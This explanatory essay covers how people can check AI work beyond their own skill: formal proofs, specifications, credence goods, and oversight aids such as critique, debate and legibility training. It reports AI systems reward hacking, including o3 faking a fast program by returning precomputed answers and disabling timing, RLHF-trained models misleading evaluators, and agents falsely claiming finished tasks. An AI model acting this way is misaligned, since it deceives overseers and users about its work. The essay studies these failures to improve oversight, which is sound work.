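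The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke the central argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised another 14, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Lean would not accept a formal proof that rested on a sign error. But a wrong claim or a missing hypothesis can pass a machine check if the formal statement is wrong but still provable. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the results that have no Lean proof.

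Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed them itself, and OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a Lean proof would still show that each theorem is true, but there was no human request to check the theorem against.

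A Lean proof also does not make a paper understandable. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this amounts to an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That understanding is necessary if someone asked for an explanation, but not if they asked only whether a theorem is true.

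### A true theorem beside a doubtful proof

A machine check of a theorem is little evidence that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted it even though the supplied argument was wrong.

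They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI presented its Lean code as a formal version of the results in its paper. But at one point, the paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

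Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code would be enough for a user who asked whether the theorem is true, but not for one who asked whether the paper's argument is sound, because the code doesn't check that argument.

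### Specifications for software

Programs can have formal statements too, called specifications, which set out what a program must do. In some programming languages, such as Dafny, a tool can try to prove that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Such a proof is a stronger guarantee than Sumner had for the translation of Bun, since tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote down. But a proof doesn't cover behaviour that the specification leaves out.

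The shop owner who wants the duplicates removed from her customer list could first require that no two entries on the new list belong to the same customer. A program that deletes every entry would meet this requirement. She could add that every customer on the old list must still appear, and that each entry must be an exact copy of an old one. Even then, the program could shuffle the order. Someone also has to define "the same customer", and she can see as well as any programmer that "same surname and same address" is not an adequate definition.

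She may not be able to read the specification in its formal language, and a plain-English version would be another translation that could be wrong. But she can test the specification with examples. She takes a list of six customers, works out the correct result by hand, and adds three wrong ones: an empty list, one with a wife missing, and one with a stranger added. A tool can then check whether the specification accepts the correct result and rejects the others. If the specification accepts the empty list, it is missing a condition.

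Shuvendu Lahiri (2024) used a similar idea in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. He scored Dafny specifications by testing them automatically against examples of what the program should do. The scores agreed closely with human judgements and in some cases exposed mistakes in them. Writing the examples doesn't require programming skill, only a clear idea of the right answer in small cases, but they reveal only the omissions that somebody thought to test.

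### Statements that few people can read

Fermat's Last Theorem is unusual among deep results because almost anyone can read its statement. Browning and colleagues rated how hard it would be to put the main results of 207 papers into Lean. Only 40 could be stated directly with the definitions in Mathlib. Another 30 relied on definitions that would take a major research project to write. In some fields, including symplectic geometry and parts of number theory, theorems often cannot yet be stated in Lean.

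Even where the definitions exist, reading them correctly takes knowledge of the field. Browning and colleagues found that authors often rely on conventions they don't state. For example, "solution" of a differential equation has several meanings, and a paper does not always make clear which one applies. When the team could not tell what a theorem meant, they wrote to its authors. A reader from outside the field might not notice the ambiguity.

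Most requests people make of AI systems have no formal version. Nobody knows how to write one for a fair summary, a persuasive letter or a sensible treatment plan.

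## Requirements that cannot be judged without the skill

When a request has no formal version, a checker has to judge the response by examining it. This works for a word limit, but for some other requirements, a person without the skill can read every word carefully and still have no basis for a verdict. Common requirements of this kind concern superlatives, absence, completeness, purpose and effort.

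### Five kinds

A weak chess player who asks for the strongest move in a position can check that the suggested move is legal. To check that it is the strongest, they would have to know that no other legal move is better, and if they could work that out, they would not have needed to ask.

The shop owner might want an order form for her website with no security flaws. She can place a test order and watch it arrive, but a flaw might appear only when an attacker types something she would never think to type. Passing the program's tests doesn't rule out such a flaw. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a repair can pass all the existing tests and still leave the vulnerable behaviour in place.

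A tenant asks an AI to list everything in his lease that could cost him money. He can check each item on the list against the lease, but he cannot tell from the list whether the AI left out a clause. To find out, he would have to read the whole lease and recognize which clauses could cost him money.

People who report a fault usually want the AI to fix the cause and not just the symptom. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP. Its range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when given the number 9.9 and an empty list. PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition that had treated this input as text. Another possible patch adds a check just before the crash and raises an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing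 tests. But the second patch also rejects a number paired with text, such as 9.9 and '0', which PHP's developers want the function to accept. A user who sees only that the crash is gone can't tell the patches apart.

It is even harder to judge whether a system tried its best, because the evaluator has to know what it could have produced. An expert may see that a better answer exists without knowing whether this system could have found it. A log records how long the system worked and how many approaches it tried, but not what it was capable of. A long answer looks like hard work, and in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations.

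### What they have in common

A checker can recognise these requirements by asking whether the verdict depends on knowing what a better answer or an unseen consequence would have been. A better answer might be a stronger move, a longer list or the result of a more serious attempt. An unseen consequence might be a break-in, or an error message when somebody types '0'.

The wording of a requirement is a poor guide to whether it can be judged without the skill. "The cheapest of these five quotes" is a superlative, but anyone can check it because they have all five quotes to compare. "No use of the letter e" is an absence, but a word processor can confirm it. Even a claim about every possible input can be judged if a tool can prove it and the specification is right.

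Rejecting a response can be much easier than accepting it. If someone shows the tenant an expensive clause that the AI left out, he can see that the list is incomplete. To accept the list, he needs to know that the AI left out no such clause. Critique and debate, in which AI systems look for faults in each other's work, exploit this difference. But a counterexample doesn't always help, because the weak chess player may be shown a stronger move and not see why it is stronger.

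### A million lines of code

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI imagine a superhuman AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. They think people could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the AI answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. If developers trained such a model on human judgements, it would be unclear how the model would behave on work too complicated for those people to supervise.

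The Bun port was about that long, and Sumner could still check many of his requirements without reading every line. "Follows the user's intentions" covers those requirements, such as the form of the code and the limits on what the AI may touch, but it also covers the absence of new bugs, which his checks could not establish.

Sumner could at least compare the new program with the old one, but someone who asks for a completely new program has nothing to compare it with and may not have decided how it should behave in unusual cases.

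Similarly, only some checks of an AI's honesty require the skill. If an AI says it ran the tests, a checker can look in the log, but if it says the program never sends customer data to anyone else, the checker needs to understand the program. Whether code is safe to run also depends almost entirely on what the code does not do.

People without the skill can therefore judge some things about a million lines of code, and the argument goes too far if it means they can judge nothing. But a program can meet every requirement they can judge and still violate the user's intentions. It can do the right task, pass its tests and stay within scope, yet contain one line that copies card numbers to a stranger. So people without the skill can sometimes show that such a program fails to follow the user's intentions, but they can't show that it succeeds.

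Burns and colleagues still saw hope for supervision despite this. They expected a model able to write complicated code to know whether the code follows the instructions, so a supervisor would only need to draw out that knowledge.

### When training rewards approval

Training can make the problem worse if it rewards responses for looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge the work of two small language models before and after RLHF.

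One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

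For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards, one based on human judgements of answers and arguments in the same task, and the other on the preferences of visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

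| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers it gave after training were more convincing.

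The evaluators put in as much effort as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained than before (558 seconds against 540). But the model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and the evidence it invented for them more believable. Its wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. The flawed reward was probably the cause, because models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead misled people far less often.

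These evaluators lacked time more than skill. Other people had established the right answers to the reading questions by working without a time limit. The study also did not compare evaluators of different ability, so applying its findings to people who couldn't do the task at all is an extrapolation. It seems a reasonable one, since someone who could never find an error is worse off than someone who needs an hour to find it.

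The programming result also depends on the choice of reward, which inherently allowed some incorrect programs to pass. Still, the reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63), so it was a fair stand-in for their approval.

### What later studies add

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed AI analyses of a TV company's sales to ten marketing and sales staff with no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants read plain-English accounts of what the code did. Virk and Liu warned them with every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered bonuses to the three who did best. Nobody found faults consistently. Participants noticed explicit errors more often than omissions, and no one identified the factors missing from the AI's sales model.

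But they had the skill to notice some of the faults they missed. Most of them didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing staff know about. When the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 and tried only $1,000, five of the ten noticed. In a second survey, Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the same fault. So when people misjudge a requirement, that doesn't prove that judging it takes a skill they lack.

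Skilled people also approve much faulty work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged short AI-written statements of conditions that a function's result must satisfy. They judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. These statements are a simple kind of specification, so the result is also evidence against the hope that people can always read a short specification instead of a long program.

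Kaufman and colleagues also asked programmers to rate the completeness of the AI's statements. In one of their examples, a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The AI's statement is incomplete because it checks only the cases where the function returns "true". The programmers' completeness ratings rose with the number of planted bugs that a statement could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18.

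Some verdicts require the skill, but having it doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers reviewed 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful and decided that eight had failed.

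Many people don't attempt a demanding check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that 52.8% of researchers' accounts of using AI-written code mention running it, 3% mention automated tests and 2% mention review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they described.

These studies measure how well people judge AI work but do not compare models before and after training, so they do not show how far Wen and colleagues' result applies to current models.

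### Repairs that stop the symptom

Software repair gives the clearest figures on whether an AI achieved the purpose of a task, because researchers can compare its patch with the developers' fix. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected 534 bugs that crash the core of the Linux operating system. AI agents stopped 74% of the crashes on the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches closely matched the developers' fixes.

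The share of proper repairs probably lies between those figures. A crash can stop because the patch has disabled something useful, so 74% is likely too high. The lower figure may be too low. Huang and colleagues had an AI model compare the patches and told it to count two as equivalent only if their structure and logic were the same, which could exclude a different patch that was just as good.

Le and colleagues used a less strict comparison. They took 112 past bugs from 84 projects and ran each AI patch against the tests the developers had added with their own fix. For the PHP bug, that test checks that range() still gives the right list for 9.9 and '0'. Many patches stopped the original crash, but few passed these tests, and newer models did only slightly better. The experiments relied largely on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, so current models may do better.

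Anyone can run such a test and read the result, but writing it took someone who knew what PHP should do with inputs close to the one that crashed. The check still requires that skill, though an expert can supply it once, in advance.

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, apply broader standards than a benchmark's tests do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after feedback.

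METR had already met the same difficulty in its own evaluations. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes models that got high scores in ways the task designers had not intended. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled a step needed for accurate timing, which made it appear almost infinitely fast.

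A computer calculates the score in such tasks, but METR observed that it often takes specific domain knowledge to tell whether a high score comes from a clever optimisation or a brittle hack. An expert knows roughly how fast a legitimate program can be and what an acceptable shortcut looks like. Here o3 described the trick in a comment that almost anyone could follow, but without the comment, a reviewer would have had to understand the code.

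METR's staff reviewed suspicious runs by hand, and some reviews required familiarity with the task and careful reading. They expect hacks to become harder to tell from intended behaviour as models improve, and think they might lose confidence in their own reviews.

### Buying a repair

People faced this problem with mechanics and doctors long before they faced it with AI. Economists call goods and services "credence goods" when the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. The standard example in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) is a car repair. The customer can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

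Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish undertreatment, where the repair is too small to solve the problem, from overtreatment, where it is bigger than necessary, and overcharging, where the customer pays for work the mechanic didn't do. A dishonest mechanic chooses among them based on what the customer can check. If the customer pays only when the car works, undertreatment earns nothing, so the mechanic can instead make a small adjustment and charge for a large repair. If the customer also asks to see the replaced parts, overcharging no longer works, but the mechanic can replace parts that were fine.

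Each check removes one kind of fraud and leaves the mechanic free to use another. Similarly, checking only whether the PHP patch fixes the crash leaves the rest of the function unprotected. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention a stranger in a city who can't be sure that a taxi driver is taking the shortest route, where "shortest" is a superlative. They also mention experts whose diagnostic effort nobody can observe.

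Old surveys suggest that the worry is justified. One estimated that more than half of car repairs in the United States were unnecessary. A Swiss study found that an average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that customers of expert services can't tell which seller served them well, so they can't easily solve the problem by shopping around.

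The comparison with AI is limited because a mechanic in these models knows which repair the car needs and profits from hiding it. An AI system doesn't charge for extra work, and it may supply the wrong fix because it can't find the right one. But training on human approval rewards a system for looking right, and Wen and colleagues found that this can make it better at convincing people it is correct without making it correct more often.

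Sometimes the buyer lacks evidence rather than skill. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that some economists also apply the term "credence goods" to products such as tuna caught without harming dolphins. Shoppers know what they want but can't see how the boat fished. An honest observer on board could supply the missing evidence, just as a log can show whether an AI touched a forbidden file. In car repair, however, an observer in the garage would not help a customer who doesn't understand engines.

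### Asking for something checkable

A user can often reword a request so that the part nobody can judge disappears.

| Original requirement | A version that anyone can check | How a response could meet it and still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest move | A move that a named chess program ranks first | The program misjudges the position |
| No security flaws | A named scanner reports no problems | The scanner doesn't look for the flaw |
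| Everything in the lease that could cost money | Every clause that mentions a sum of money | A clause makes the tenant responsible for the roof |
| Fix the cause of the crash | The crash stops, and ten other inputs still give the right results | An eleventh input now fails |
| Try your hardest | Work for two hours and list the approaches tried | The system spends the time on poor approaches |

Sometimes the user loses nothing when a request is reworded. A person who asks for the best laptop may really want one that costs less than £600 and runs a certain program, in which case the reworded request describes what they need better. A good chess program also evaluates moves so accurately that few players would notice a difference between its top choice and the best move.

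In other cases, the new, checkable requirement covers only part of what the user wanted. The gap may be small at first and grow as the system gets better at meeting that requirement. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model on such a requirement, passing two simple tests, and the model became better at satisfying evaluators without writing more correct programs.

Choosing a good substitute can also take the skill that the user lacks. The tenant might search for sums of money, but a property lawyer would know to look for repair clauses. Using a poor substitute is worse than admitting the gap if the tenant comes away believing that somebody has checked the whole lease.

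Adding the checkable version is usually better than replacing the original with it. The shop owner can ask for an order form that has no security flaws and passes a named scanner. Including the broader requirement lets her tell the system what she wants, which may influence what it does even though she can't check the result. She can then record that the form passed the scan and that nobody has judged whether it is free of flaws. If it will take card payments, she has good reason to pay a security specialist to examine it before she puts it online.

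## Getting help with what a person cannot judge alone

A security specialist might cost the shop owner more than the order form is worth to her, so she could ask a second AI system to help her judge the form instead. That is worth doing only if it makes her less likely to accept a flawed form, and the second system might miss the same flaws as the first or mislead her about them.

### Testing an aid

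Researchers test aids like this with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the aid to reach their verdicts, and the experts then score those verdicts. For the order form, fifty shop owners could judge a set of forms with an AI's help and another fifty could judge the same forms alone. Security specialists would then mark both sets of verdicts to find the false acceptance rate with and without the aid.

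If no expert exists, nobody can check whether an aid has helped non-experts judge correctly. They may become more confident or agree with each other more often, but neither shows that they are right. Researchers therefore test aids on tasks with known answers and hope that the results hold for harder ones. A 2025 study of four oversight games gives some reason to doubt this, because supervisors succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger (cited in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

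People using an aid should also judge better than they would by believing the AI. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching test in which people who could talk to a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This strategy can beat the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't.

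In one test, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a 2023 OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better by copying them.

Participants who copied the model would also have accepted every wrong answer. Each participant got one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer, so the false acceptance rate was about 62%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

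### Asking an AI for the verdict

The shop owner could skip the conversation and ask the second system whether the first one did its job. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this on agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Among 9,876 customer service conversations from tau2-bench, the benchmark Im used, such claims made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail.

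Advani used AUROC to measure how well AI judges could tell these conversations from real successes. AUROC is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading conversations without the agent's closing message. Three of the judges also got the full specification of what the agent was supposed to do, and the best of them reached 0.632. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the work was done. They were older models, and newer ones may do better.

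A simple program that had learned which words and phrases go with false claims scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations for a person to read, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it must be trained on examples of known failures.

Anyone with access to the database can look for the refund. The AI judges were therefore unreliable on a requirement that people with the right evidence can judge without special skill. Other aids leave the verdict to the person and try to give them something they can check.

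### Splitting the work into pieces

Some judgements are too hard as a whole but manageable in parts. The person or an AI divides the work, the person judges each piece, and a rule combines the results into a verdict. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used this idea as the basis for a training method called iterated amplification.

The tenant who wants to know everything in his lease that could cost him money could go through its 40 clauses one at a time. An AI explains in plain English what each clause obliges him to do, and he decides whether that could cost him anything. Because the clauses are numbered, he no longer has to wonder whether the AI left one out. If he wrongly flags 2% of harmless clauses, he has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, but a false alarm only means asking a lawyer a question.

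Splitting can also hide a problem that appears only when the pieces are read together. One clause might say that the tenant maintains "the premises", and another, thirty pages later, that "the premises" include the roof. Neither clause looks expensive on its own, but together they make the tenant responsible for maintaining the roof.

The tenant also depends on the AI to explain each clause honestly. If it calls a repair clause a formality, he will accept the clause. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a way to rely less on the AI's honesty: a person accepts a claim only after it passes several checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If that limit is 20%, a false claim passes three checks at most 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The AI's answers can influence what the person asks next, so the limit has to hold whatever the AI has said before.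 It's hard to see how the tenant would establish such a limit for his own reading of a lease.

Virk and Liu's study of marketing staff offers a little evidence that splitting helps people. A larger share of participants noticed the AI's pricing mistake when they saw its method in separate steps.

The results for AI judges are weaker. Giving Advani's judges a checklist left the best score at 0.576, the same as with plain instructions. Telling them to go through the conversation turn by turn raised it only to 0.590. *EduPanel*, an AI judge of teaching videos, divides its work among three agents, but a single call to the model that did all the work had the same average error. Dividing the work did produce notes that a person could inspect.

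*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step before a judge decides. With one pair of advisers, the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with a debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method depends on at least one adviser disputing a false claim. If both make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge gets no warning.

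### AI-written critiques

A critic model is given the request and the response and lists possible faults. The person then checks each one and decides whether to accept the response. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that critiques from a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues showed the same for code in 2024. Critics also reported problems that did not exist.

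A critique can give a person one specific claim to check instead of the general claim that there are no flaws. The shop owner cannot tell whether her form is free of security flaws, but if a critic tells her that typing a certain line into the address box brings up another customer's order, she can try it.

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its answer and there was no critic. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where it cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

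The critic also helped on puzzles that the judge could rarely solve. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself. With a critic, its score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 14 points, on a measure that weights both equally. This is encouraging, because a wrong answer to such a puzzle often contradicts one of the examples, and a contradiction is easier to see once someone points it out.

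In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judges also checked the proposed answer far less often once they had a critique, and summarised the critique instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a person could make the same mistake by weighing a critique as a second opinion instead of checking its claims.

In the *EduPanel* study, twelve raters with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. Nobody rescored the videos without the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The reference scores used to measure error also drew partly on the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when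 measured against references built only from the raters' first scores.

In one case, the AI supplied knowledge the raters lacked by pointing out a mistake in a biology video. The video's explanation had DNA being copied during the first phase of meiosis, but DNA is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it.

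The raters were less good at noticing the AI's mistakes, and missed more than half of the errors that the researchers had planted in its scores. They missed this many even though the researchers had made the test easier by dropping any planted error that a rater could not confirm from the video.

The raters rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping a score is the right response to a bad suggestion, but raters who adopted good advice and ignored bad advice would have revised much more often when the AI's score was correct.

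Someone who relies on a critic assumes that it reports the faults it finds. If it invents faults, they lose time and may reject good work, but they can often discover the invention by checking, whereas they have nothing to check if it withholds a real fault. The shop owner can partly test for this by giving the critic a few forms with known flaws and counting how many it reports, though a critic that recognised the test could behave differently on the real form.

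### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. The judge doesn't need to trust either side, because each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. This works only if lying convincingly is generally harder than refuting a lie.

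A weak chess player could use a debate between two AI systems to test the claim that a move is the strongest. One system defends the move, the other proposes a better one, and they play out the consequences until one side loses a queen. The player can recognize a lost queen but might never see a small positional advantage.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 non-experts across five conditions and asked them about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns per side, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the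 general topic.

In another condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made the same comparison with claims about COVID-19.

| Study and aid | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
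| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The participants had started below 50%, so some of the rise could come from people abandoning a wrong belief without learning which answer was right. The comparison with a single adviser may also overstate debate's advantage, because Carro and colleagues made the adviser argue for the false statement in half of the sessions. An adviser that argued for the answer it rated as correct would probably mislead people less often.

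Accuracy was higher among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74% of whom were right. Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave confident people more weight. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help.

None of this shows that debate works on hard tasks. The questions were simple, though they concerned obscure facts, and Carro and colleagues say their results may not extend to problems with many steps of reasoning. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts.

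Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. It is therefore uncertain whether results from AI judges apply to people, or results from people to AI judges.

Debate rewards the better liar if lying is easier than refuting lies. A debater might make an obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but contains a flaw the judge cannot find, or might learn to exploit the judge's habits. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

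But this depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. The drawback of the limit is that some real faults take more than 150 words to explain.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Legibility training changes how the system writes its response so that a weaker checker can follow it and find any mistakes, whereas the other aids add something to a finished response. The person reads the solution and gives a verdict as usual.

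Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI developed the best-known version in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They then trained a larger model in a helpful role, where it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a sneaky role, where it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. They repeated this over several rounds so that the verifier kept learning from new misleading solutions.

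People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, their accuracy rose on the helpful solutions and fell on the sneaky ones. The training can therefore make work easier to judge, but only if the system is playing the helpful role, and a person cannot tell from a clear solution which role produced it. A system trying to deceive would have learned to do it better, much as RLHF made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

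Writing for a weaker checker also made the model less accurate. It solved 60% of grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

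Researchers also disagree about what legibility means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some define it by how well a weak checker can reject bad responses, and others by whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. A checker needs legibility in the first sense, because an argument can read smoothly and still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in. A proof assistant would stop at the missing step, but a person or a small language model may not notice it.

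Both methods need problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions that somebody has marked as right or wrong. Developers can't train a verifier this way on work that nobody can mark, so they would have to train on easier work and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over.

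## Writing demonstrations of compliance without superior skill

Somebody has to write the examples before developers can train a model on easier work. The response in a demonstration shows both skill and compliance, but its writer may be able to supply only the compliance. An office worker with no legal training can't reliably list everything in a lease that could cost the tenant money. But they can show a model how to do the task the user set rather than a similar one, keep to limits, ask when the request is unclear, stop, and say what it didn't achieve.

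### Four demonstrations with one lease

Suppose the office worker has a 40-clause lease and writes four requests about it, with a response to each.

| Request | Demonstrated response | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| List every clause that could cost me, the tenant, money. Quote each one, and don't tell me whether to sign. | Quotes nine clauses and gives no advice | Do the task in the request and keep to its limits |
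| The same, but only for costs after I move out. | Quotes three of the nine | Let the wording of the request decide the response |
| List every clause that could cost us money. (The user might be the landlord or the tenant.) | Asks which, and lists nothing yet | Ask when the answer would change the work |
| List every clause that could cost me, the tenant, money. (One page of the lease is missing.) | Quotes eight clauses, names the four it couldn't read, and adds that it took each clause separately and didn't check how they combine | Stop where the work can't continue, and report what is undone |

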